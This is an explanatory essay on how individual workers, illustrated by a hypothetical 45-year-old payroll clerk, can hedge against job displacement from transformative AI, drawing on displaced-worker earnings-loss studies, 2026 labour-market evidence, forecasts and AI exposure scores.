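# How Individual Workers Can Hedge Against Displacement by Transformative AI

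## What a worker is hedging against

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer closes, moves, lacks work or abolishes the position. Economists have followed displaced workers for decades, mainly in the United States and Scandinavia, and usually find that the harm outlasts unemployment. Even after finding a new job, a displaced worker often earns less for years than similar workers who kept theirs, a gap called the earnings loss. Generative AI, which writes text and code and increasingly carries out whole office tasks, has given many more people a reason to think about displacement before it happens.

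A hedge is a step a worker takes in advance to gain something, or lose less, if a feared event happens. It usually leaves the worker somewhat worse off if the event never comes. Saving against a layoff is a simple example. It is also a form of self-insurance, which means covering a loss from one's own savings or household income rather than through an insurer. How much self-insurance a person needs depends on where they live, since unemployment benefits can last up to two years in Denmark and about six months in most American states. Other hedges rely on the job market, such as finding a steadier employer, learning a second occupation, or moving to a town with more openings, and they help only if employers are still hiring.

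A hypothetical payroll clerk is 45, has spent twelve years in the job and earns $50,000 a year. Some of her skills are occupation-specific, meaning they earn more in one occupation than in any other. These include knowing the filing deadlines, the rules on deductions and how one payroll program works. Much of her job once consisted of routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, so programmers could automate them before modern AI. She still handled exceptions and disputes about overtime. AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, can now attempt much of that work too.

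### Three scenarios

Transformative AI is AI that can do enough paid work to change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. For a worker such as a clerk, the form of that change matters more than its size, but the definition specifies only the size.

Under partial displacement, AI removes work in some occupations while others keep hiring. A clerk may lose her job, but care homes and building firms still want people, and her difficulty is moving into that work without a large pay cut. Under broad displacement, demand for labour falls in most occupations within a few years. She then competes with many other people for work, and the employers she might have turned to are also cutting staff. Under near-complete automation, machines can do almost all paid work more cheaply than people, and whether she has income from outside a job matters more than which job she can get.

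Economists disagree about what happens to wages at that far end. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), model wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work left for people, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, is less definite. Full automation of production would raise growth dramatically and shrink labour's share of income. Because wages would be a small share of an enormous output, they could rise or fall, so a worker cannot plan on either.

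### AI and employment at the end of 2026

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether AI can do paid work from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to data analysis, which took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese trade report. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's new model, about sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier.

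Most salaried jobs are less clearly defined than freelance projects, which start with a written brief and end with a file. The research group Epoch AI therefore tested AI models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newest models still fell short of the standard Epoch sets for an employee. An employer can do a lot with these models, but still needs someone to find what they missed.

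Layoffs have not risen. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, 1% of payrolls, and in early November the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000, the lowest in the history of the series. But hiring is also low. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports these figures alongside a hiring rate of only 3.4%.

Young workers have felt this most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It groups occupations by AI exposure, which is the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up, not a forecast of job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. The study's headline figure is that young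 workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The study found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no economy-wide displacement.

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they control for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it appears where people use AI to replace tasks, not where they use it to assist. Interest rates alone don't easily explain that pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, also suggests that AI played a part. Among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings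 fell by 13%, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors.

The estimates for office workers of all ages are rougher. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups, calculated in November that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report the researchers' caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic over-hiring may explain part of the gap. A slightly flatter trend line would also remove many of the missing jobs from the estimate.

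Studies from abroad are less alarming. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and AI is a poor explanation for that decline.

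None of this puts the payroll clerk in immediate danger of dismissal. But if she were displaced, she could find it harder to get another job, because hiring is the part of the labor market that has weakened.

### What the null results leave possible

Many studies have now found no clear effect of AI on employment. These null results are more reassuring if the studies could have detected even a small effect.

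Researchers at Anthropic, whose paper Fortune (2026) described in March, found that unemployment had not doubled from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of occupations, a change their method would clearly detect. This rules out a white-collar version of the 2008 recession but provides little evidence about smaller job losses.

*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that employed Americans spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, and that they said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. The paper measures displacement as the proportional fall in employment per unit of working time spent with AI. If employers had turned every saved hour into lower employment, this measure would be 0.36 in one of the paper's two main comparisons and 0.35 in the other. The survey data are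 compatible with values up to 0.39 and 0.45, respectively. The null results therefore don't rule out that all the time AI saves has already become lost employment.

A loss of about two jobs in a hundred could be too small to distinguish from statistical noise, but a loss several times that size is unlikely under the same assumptions. Those assumptions are strong, including that employment responds to AI time in the same way in every occupation. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing the results, and their calculation does not show that any displacement took place.

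A simpler reason for caution is that the ADP records stop in June 2026, when no agent had yet passed 17% on the Remote Labor Index, so they cannot show any effect of the autumn's models on employment. According to a review by Brookings, the Washington research institute, past technologies showed up in economic data years or even decades after they arrived, once firms had reorganised around them.

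### How far the forecasts spread

Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers over the whole transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. He has spoken of about 15 million workers over a decade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, notes that the bank's August 2025 estimate was 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%, also assuming that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. In the consultancy McKinsey's *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect about 11 million workers to need a new occupation within ten years, with a range of 6 to 16 million. They expect much of the decline to be in office and administrative support, where the payroll clerk works. Both forecasts describe partial displacement, and the McKinsey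 group thinks the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, declined to pick a single number. Their model divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else, lets AI take over a growing share of cognitive tasks, and makes displaced workers search for jobs across the divide. It gives these figures for the start of 2030:

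| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, against the path without AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, against the path without AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The extreme column would look like broad displacement to office workers, and cognitive occupations employ about 62% of workers. Yet pay in other occupations rises by a third, so a clerk who had managed to become an electrician would be better off than before. That result depends on leaving out rapid advances in robotics, as the paper acknowledges. Capable robots would make those other occupations less of a refuge.

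The model also assumes that displaced workers fare better than they have in the past. A worker who moves into the other group immediately earns that group's full wage, with no penalty for lost seniority or occupation-specific skill. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the model, acknowledges a related point from its reviewers, that the model gives only a coarse picture of workers' losses from displacement because it does not follow individuals.

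The people who build AI or forecast its capabilities make more extreme predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts AI capabilities rather than unemployment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main new evidence is an outside estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, though the estimators would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

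These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because AI may be able to do a job well before firms use it to replace workers. Goldman assumes a modest gain in productivity and spreads the adjustment over a decade. The AI Futures Project expects a machine that could do nearly everything, which would make a 15% productivity gain look very small, but firms would still have to adopt it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that adoption will eliminate much office work. Lichtenberg reports that he compares a job to a sandwich in which the bun of checking and supervision grows while the meat shrinks. Nobody now knows how capable AI will become or how fast firms will adopt it. If the capability forecast is right and adoption is fast, displacement will be more than partial. If either condition fails, the clerk may have years to adjust.

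### Evidence from earlier shocks

No country has lived through transformative AI, so the evidence on hedges comes from smaller disruptions.

Mass layoffs give the cleanest measure of what losing a job costs. When a plant shuts, workers lose their jobs regardless of performance, so researchers can compare them with similar people at surviving firms with little concern that the employer singled out the weakest. Drawing on this literature, Korinek and colleagues estimate that displaced workers who find new jobs take a pay cut of 10% to 20%, with the largest losses among those who change occupation. But most mass layoffs hit one employer or industry while others keep hiring.

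The China shock, the surge of Chinese imports into the United States in the 1990s and 2000s, hit whole communities, and it hit some local labour markets much harder than others. Brookings connects it with older work showing that after a shock like this, a state's employment tends to stay permanently below its previous path. This is the best evidence on whether moving away helps, but it may not apply well to the payroll clerk, because office work is not especially concentrated in particular places.

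The closest precedent for AI is the automation of routine work, which has been displacing clerks, secretaries and machine operators for decades. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Lichtenberg, reporting Briggs's research, writes that across 25 occupations upended by technology, employment fell an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. If AI follows the same course, quiet years like 2026 are a poor guide to the risk, and displaced workers would lose their jobs when other employers had stopped hiring.

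Researchers in all three literatures face the same problem, called selection, when they study remedies rather than losses. People who retrain, move or save differ from those who do not, so their better results may not come from the step they took. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer lays off a hundred payroll clerks and forty of them complete a course in medical billing. Two years later the forty earn $46,000 on average and the other sixty earn $40,000, and the college advertises a gain of $6,000. But the forty had savings to live on while they studied, and fewer of them had a sick parent at home. If they would have earned $44,000 without the course, it raised their earnings by $2,000, and selection accounts for the other $4,000. Researchers cannot observe the $44,000 and have to estimate it, most convincingly where a lottery or an arbitrary cut-off decided who got a place.

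## How much a lost job costs and who loses least

Researchers measure a displaced worker's earnings loss against the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs, so the loss can be larger than the fall in her own pay. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 before her employer closes and $36,000 the year after, while similar workers elsewhere go from $50,000 to $51,000. Her pay fell by $14,000, but her earnings loss is $15,000 because she also missed the $1,000 increase that the other workers received.

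### How the studies work

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992; published in a journal in 1993) set the pattern for this research. It uses Pennsylvania tax records of each worker's quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986. The sample is people who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974, including those who left between 1980 and 1986. A departure counts as part of a mass layoff if the firm's employment in the following year was more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. The paper compares these workers, quarter by quarter, with people who stayed with their employers throughout. Most later studies either keep the 30% rule or use complete closures, and require at least three years in the job.

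Any estimate of the earnings lost to a layoff has to start from earnings well before it. In Pennsylvania, the earnings of workers who would later lose their jobs started slipping about three years before the layoff and were about $1,000 below the expected level by the last quarter before it. Using only the final year before the layoff as the baseline would have made the estimated loss nearly 50% smaller.

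Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, give a clear version of the full calculation. They sort workers by year, sex and industry, and estimate each person's chance of displacement from earlier earnings, age, tenure and employer size. They pair every displaced worker with the person in the same group whose estimated chance was closest, but who did not lose a job. Then they estimate this equation, known as an event study:

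yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ γₖ·1[t = dᵢ + k] + Σₖ θₖ·1[t = dᵢ + k]·Dᵢ + βXᵢₜ + rᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the earnings of worker i in year t. The constant αᵢ captures lasting differences between workers, such as ability, and λₜ captures what affected everyone in year t. The year of displacement is dᵢ (for a comparison worker, the year the matched worker lost a job), and k is the number of years before or after it. The bracketed term equals 1 when year t is k years from displacement and 0 otherwise, so γₖ is the path of earnings common to both groups. Dᵢ equals 1 only for displaced workers, so θₖ is the extra change in their earnings. For example, θ₁ is the loss after one year and θ₅ the loss after five. Xᵢₜ adjusts for age, and rᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder.

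θₖ measures the effect of losing the job only if the two groups' earnings would otherwise have moved in parallel. They would not have done so if employers had dismissed workers whose pay was going to stagnate anyway. Jacobson and colleagues therefore let each worker have a separate earnings trend, and the estimated loss grew slightly. Another check, which Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, describe, compares everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms. The employer's choice of whom to dismiss then drops out of the comparison, and the results hardly change.

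Some doubt remains about the evidence from layoffs where the workplace stays open. In *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement*, Birinci, Park and See (2025) use Canadian records that give the reason for each departure. They find that layoffs in the run-up to a mass layoff fall disproportionately on less productive workers, who also fare worse afterwards. Employers have less scope to select workers this way when the whole workplace closes.

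Estimated losses also depend on the comparison group. Some studies, including the Pennsylvania one, require comparison workers to stay with one employer for the whole period. In the European data of Bertheau and colleagues, that requirement can double the estimated loss, because it compares displaced workers with people whose careers went unusually smoothly. The gap between a 25% loss in one study and a 12% loss in another may therefore be due as much to study design as to the labour markets studied.

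Mass layoffs also hurt the pay of workers who keep their jobs. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with coworkers who had stayed at the same shrinking firms, the estimated loss was about a fifth smaller, because the coworkers' pay had fallen behind too. Measuring losses against people who are still employed would be seriously flawed under broad displacement. If AI lowered the pay of everyone still employed, the gap between them and displaced workers could narrow while both groups became poorer.

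### The size of the loss

Six years after a mass layoff, the Pennsylvania workers were earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their former pay. Their earnings recovered little after the third year. Pennsylvania was in a deep recession for part of the period, but the researchers estimate that a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's would have reduced the long-term loss by only 30%.

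Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records to study job losses nationwide. Their main group is men aged 50 or younger who had held their job for at least three years before losing it in a mass layoff between 1980 and 2005. Men laid off while the economy was growing earned 25% less than expected in the first year, and those laid off in a recession earned 39% less. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still about 10% and 15–20%, respectively.

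To add up losses over many years, economists convert them to a present value. They discount later losses because a sum of money today, invested at interest, would grow to cover a larger loss in the future. Over twenty years, and at a discount rate of 5%, the average man in the study lost 1.71 years of his former pay. The total depended heavily on when he lost the job:

| National unemployment rate in the year of job loss | Loss, in years of former pay | Share of future earnings lost |
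|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

Women aged 21 to 50 lost 1.5 years' pay on average, but 3.3 years' pay if they lost their jobs in a recession. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, with 11.9% unemployment, is outside the range of these data, so extending the table to estimate losses in that scenario would be risky, particularly since all these recessions ended.

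Location matters about as much as timing. Bertheau and colleagues applied one design to seven European countries, with these results:

| | Earnings loss after one year | Earnings loss after five years | Fall in employment after five years (percentage points) | Share of five-year wage loss due to a lower-paying employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 | 44% |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 | 51% |
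| France | 20% | 12% | 6 | 68% |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 | 57% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 | about 100% |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 | 49% |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 | 35% |

Much of the difference comes from people who never return to work. Between 15% and 25% of Spanish, Italian and Portuguese workers who lost their jobs in 2010 had still not found new ones five years later. The figures for earnings losses don't count unemployment benefits. Denmark and Sweden also have more generous welfare states than the southern countries, so household incomes probably differ in the same direction, though the researchers call that speculative.

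### Where the loss comes from

An early draft of *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2017) separates the effects of hours and hourly pay, both of which Washington State requires employers to report. Among workers who lost long-held jobs in and after the 2008 recession, lost hours explain almost all of the first-year earnings loss. After five years, these workers still earned 16% less than a comparison group, and lower hourly pay accounted for about half of that gap. Their hours partly recovered, but their hourly pay dropped when the job ended and then barely changed.

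Hourly pay stays low partly because some employers pay everyone more than other firms do for similar work. Economists call the difference an employer premium and estimate it by tracking how people's wages change when they move between firms. Suppose the payroll clerk would earn $46,000 at a typical employer, $4,000 less than she earns now. She would lose that $4,000 even if she found an identical payroll job at a typical employer the next day.

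Estimates of how much the lost premium matters vary widely. In Europe, it explains between about a third and all of the fall in wages after five years. In *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, Moore and Scott-Clayton (2025) attribute a quarter of a 22% long-run earnings loss in Ohio to it, and half of the loss for former manufacturing workers. In Washington State, the 2018 version of the paper by Lachowska and colleagues puts the share at only 17%. There, 70% of displaced workers moved to employers with equal or higher premiums, yet their hourly pay still fell substantially.

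The Washington researchers instead attribute more than half of the wage loss to the end of a good match, in which a worker was unusually valuable to a particular employer. The clerk may be worth more to her firm because she knows which managers submit overtime late and how the pension scheme treats part-timers, which another firm wouldn't pay for.

The effect of losing occupation-specific skills is harder to isolate, and the closest evidence from Pennsylvania is about industries. Six years later, losses were 20% for displaced manufacturing workers who found jobs in exactly the same industry, 18% for those who moved to a different manufacturing industry, and 38% for those who left manufacturing. Skills specific to one narrow industry therefore seem to matter little, while something manufacturing jobs share, such as skills or high pay, seems to matter a lot. Selection could explain part of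 this, since workers with the best prospects may have been more likely to return to manufacturing.

*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, which models the cost of job loss, reports that displaced workers' earnings recover differently depending on whether they change occupation. When technology has made their skills less valuable, even those who stay in their occupation may not regain their old wage.

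### Who loses least

The average loss describes few people well. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) studied German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005, comparing each displaced worker with a weighted mix of up to twenty similar people whose past earnings had followed the same path. The most common loss over the next five years was only about three months' pay, and nearly a quarter of displaced workers earned more than their comparison mix. A few catastrophic losses pulled up the average. The estimate for any one worker is unreliable, since an illness or a promotion in the comparison group could distort it. But the estimates clearly varied more than those the same method gave for people who had not lost their jobs.

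*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2026) examines how far one can predict these differences. It follows about 180,000 Swedish workers who lost jobs in 21,000 closures between 1997 and 2014, and matches each with three similar workers elsewhere. On average, displaced workers lost 24% of their earnings in the first year and 8% in the tenth.

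The researchers then used a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits workers into groups by their traits, choosing the splits that best separate large losses from small ones. It averages the results of 2,000 such sets of splits. It predicts each worker's loss using only data from other closures, so her colleagues' losses can't influence the prediction. The researchers ranked workers by predicted loss and measured what each tenth actually lost. The worst-hit tenth lost 46% of their earnings in the first year, and the least-hit tenth lost 5.9%. Over seven years, the two groups lost a total of 1.98 and 0.36 years' pay, respectively.

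Age and schooling are the strongest predictors of how much a displaced worker loses. Older workers lost more at every level of schooling, and less-educated workers lost more at every age. Losses were also larger for people who had routine jobs, worked in manufacturing, had long tenure, or lived in thinly populated areas with high unemployment. A weak local job market hurt already vulnerable workers most, while those with the most favourable traits lost little wherever they lived.

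The worst-hit workers lost earnings mostly because they were out of work, and many still had no job three years later. Workers whose losses were nearer the middle more often found new jobs that paid less. A worker at risk of long unemployment therefore needs a hedge that provides a way back into work or money to live on without it, while someone who will soon find a worse-paid job needs one that replaces a smaller loss of income for longer.

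Yet people of the same age and schooling can fare very differently. Athey and colleagues divided workers into 80 groups by age and schooling, and in nearly every group they could identify a quarter who lost more than 30% and another who lost less than 15%. The worst-hit quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least-hit quarter of 55-year-olds who had left school at the minimum age. Even among people leaving the same workplace, average losses ranged from 12% for the tenth with the best prospects to 40% for the tenth with the worst.

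Losses are harder to predict in the German study, where traits observed before the closure explain less than 20% of the variation. Both results can be true because average losses can differ greatly between groups while individual losses vary even more within them. Some of the variation in the German estimates is also noise that no trait could predict. The payroll clerk can therefore learn whether she belongs to a high-risk group, but not how much she would lose if she were displaced.

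She can't change her age, and she wouldn't want to quit just to reset her twelve years of tenure. Davis and von Wachter found that men with six or more years in a job were less likely to lose it than men with three to five. By quitting, she might also lose the same employer premium that she would lose in a layoff.

She has more influence over her industry, how routine her work is and where she lives, and she can add to her schooling. But the Swedish researchers warn that their comparisons between groups aren't causal. City workers lose less partly because of who lives in cities, so a clerk who moved to Stockholm might not gain a Stockholm worker's prospects. The same caution applies to the German findings. Workers with small losses changed firms and occupations soon after the closure, while those with large losses eventually made about as many changes. Moving quickly may have helped, or the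 people who moved quickly may have had better offers.

### American job losers in 2023–25

The most recent American figures, from a January 2026 household survey, show that 3.3 million people lost a job they had held for at least three years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Displaced Workers Summary*, 2026). These losses occurred between January 2023 and December 2025. The total is 746,000 higher than in the previous survey, which covered 2021–23. The most common reason, in 44.4% of cases, was that the employer had abolished the position or shift.

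By January 2026, 66.1% of these workers had another job, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force. The share back in work was 72.9% among those aged 25 to 54, 57.3% among those aged 55 to 64, and 38.6% among those 65 and over, some of whom had presumably chosen to retire. The payroll clerk, at 45, is in the age group with the highest rate. Former sales and office workers did about as well as others, with 69.2% re-employed. Workers who had received written notice were no more likely to be back in work than those who had not.

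Displaced workers' pay in new jobs has worsened more than their re-employment rate. Among those who lost full-time jobs and found new ones, about 49% earned at least as much as before, compared with about 62% in the previous survey. The drop fits the weak hiring of the past few years, since employers with many applicants have less need to match an old salary, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible.

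These figures are more useful for tracking changes over time than for measuring the cost of a lost job. The survey has no comparison group, so a worker who matches her old pay after three years counts as having lost nothing, even if her former colleagues have had three raises. It also mixes people who had been searching for nearly three years with people who lost their jobs a few weeks earlier.

### The payroll clerk's expected loss

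Suppose that the clerk, on $50,000 a year, would lose 30% of her pay in the first year after displacement, 20% in each of years two to five, and 10% in each of years six to ten. The first-year figure lies between the American losses for good times and for recessions. With a discount rate of 3%, and each loss counted at the end of its year, the calculation is:

| | Loss per year | Total | Present value |
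|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $14,560 |
| Years 2–5 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $36,090 |
| Years 6–10 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $19,750 |
| All ten years | | $80,000 | $70,400 |

The present value of her loss, about $70,400, is 1.4 years' pay. The loss would be larger if it lasted beyond the tenth year, as it did for many of the men Davis and von Wachter studied.

The clerk's risk also depends on how likely she is to lose the job. In most of the seven European countries, between 1% and 3% of workers a year lost a long-held job in a mass layoff. In the American data, the rate was 1.9% in 1980 and 5.0% in 1983. Her expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. At 2% a year, that is about $1,400 for each year she stays exposed, and at 5% it is $3,520.

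Even this understates how much worse a bad year is, because losing a job is then not only more likely but also more costly. A 2% chance of losing 1.59 years' pay, the American average for jobs lost in an expansion, costs her an average of $1,590. A 5% chance of losing 2.82 years' pay, the average when unemployment was at least 8%, costs her an average of $7,050. Workers who stand to lose more are also more likely to be displaced. In Sweden, the estimated risk of displacement was 40% lower for those who stood to lose least than for those who stood to lose most.

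If she is risk-averse, she would pay more than the expected loss to be rid of the risk. A dollar matters more to people when they have fewer of them. The first $5,000 cut from a household budget may cancel a holiday, and the next may mean falling behind on the rent. To see how much this adds, take a single year in which the clerk has a 10% chance of earning $35,000 instead of $50,000. Her expected loss is $1,500. Assume that she has no savings or benefits and spends whatever she earns, and that a given percentage cut in spending always hurts her equally, an assumption that economists express by taking the logarithm of spending. The most she would pay to remove the risk, π, leaves her exactly as well off as taking the chance:

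ln(50,000 − π) = 0.9 × ln(50,000) + 0.1 × ln(35,000)

She would pay about $1,750 for protection, or 17% more than the expected loss. The extra grows quickly with the size of the loss. If displacement would cost her 46% of a year's pay, as it did the worst-hit tenth in Sweden, the expected loss would be $2,300 and she would pay about $2,990, or 30% more. Protection against a rare, large loss is therefore worth more to her than protection against a smaller, more likely loss with the same expected cost.

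Benefits shrink the extra amount by keeping spending from falling as far as earnings. In Sweden, taxes and benefits absorbed 71% of the first-year earnings loss for the worst-hit tenth of workers, and about half for workers with smaller losses. An American clerk whose unemployment benefits stop after six months has more reason than a Swedish clerk to pay for her own protection.

But few hedges remove the whole loss. At a 2% annual risk, a step that would cut her $70,400 loss by a quarter has an expected value of about $350 a year. Even a cautious person would struggle to justify spending several thousand dollars a year on that step, unless she had reason to think her job was much less secure than average.

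## Judging how exposed a job is to AI

Past layoff rates are a poor guide to the payroll clerk's chance of losing her job to AI. Researchers have tried to improve on them by scoring occupations for AI exposure. These scores are easy to look up, but they measure something narrower than her risk of displacement.

### How a score works

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced a score that much later research uses. They started from O*NET, a US government database that divides about a thousand occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters, and separately the AI model GPT-4, judged whether a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task rates 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is a weighted average of its task ratings:

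E = Σⱼ wⱼ·eⱼ

Here eⱼ is the rating of task j, and wⱼ is that task's weight in the job. The weights add up to 1.

O*NET OnLine's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* lists 21 tasks for the clerk's occupation. The table below groups the main ones. The hours and ratings are hypothetical, chosen to give 50%, the occupation's score in Manning and Aguirre (2026), *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*

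| Task | Share of her week | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and entering wages and deductions | 25% | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Checking time sheets and resolving discrepancies | 20% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Recording new employees, transfers and leave | 15% | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Answering questions about pay and benefits | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Balancing accounts and filing payroll tax returns | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |
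| Writing summaries and statistical reports | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| Keeping up with tax and deduction law | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| Training staff and running special programmes | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

The score depends heavily on the half marks. The clerk would score 10% if only tasks that a model could speed up alone counted, and 90% if tasks that need extra software counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues also publish versions of their score calculated in these two ways. They estimate that a model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of tasks across the American workforce, and that extra software would raise this to between 47% and 56%. Much of that software didn't exist in 2023. AI agents can now operate other programs, so a half mark for a task like entering deductions may be too low.

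Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace her, because Eloundou and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one.

### Ratings and observed use

A newer kind of score is based on how people already use AI. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and the company's records show enough people using its model, Claude, for that task at work. Full automation gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. The company then averages the results across a job's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

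The two approaches mostly agree on which tasks AI can help with, since 97% of the observed tasks were ones Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. They differ on how much of a job AI has reached. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure is 94% and the observed figure is 33%. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that several clerical and administrative occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. Data entry is an exception, with observed coverage of 67%.

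Low use could mean that AI does the work badly, or that employers haven't yet connected it to their systems, which should reassure a payroll clerk much less. Usage records can't show which explanation is right, because they come from particular AI products and don't reveal the user's occupation. A manager who asks Claude about overtime rules may raise the score for payroll clerks, while a firm that automates its payroll with another company's model doesn't affect it.

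In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics combined both approaches in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which rank 831 occupations on three theoretical and two usage scores, then sort them into four groups from low to very high. The bureau warns that the categories do not estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI. The theoretical scores also assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, so a low category is weak evidence that a job is safe from the models of late 2026.

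### The record as forecasts

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University made the best-known earlier attempt. In 2013 they judged by hand whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, trained a statistical model on those judgements, and used it to score 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

American employment grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), so anyone who had read the 47% as a forecast of mass unemployment was wrong. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could technically do, not how many jobs would disappear by a given date. The growth doesn't test their ranking either, because total employment can grow while the riskiest occupations shrink. The record is clearer for an earlier index of jobs that employers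 could move abroad. According to Anthropic, the index identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, and most of them still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

Official projections estimate how employment will change. In *Financial Clerks*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of payroll and timekeeping clerks will fall 17%, from 161,100 in 2024 to 134,200 in 2034, and expects technology that raises productivity to limit demand for them. Projections for 2025–35 show office and administrative jobs as a whole shrinking by 4%, while computer and mathematical jobs, which are rated just as exposed to AI, grow by 7.3%.

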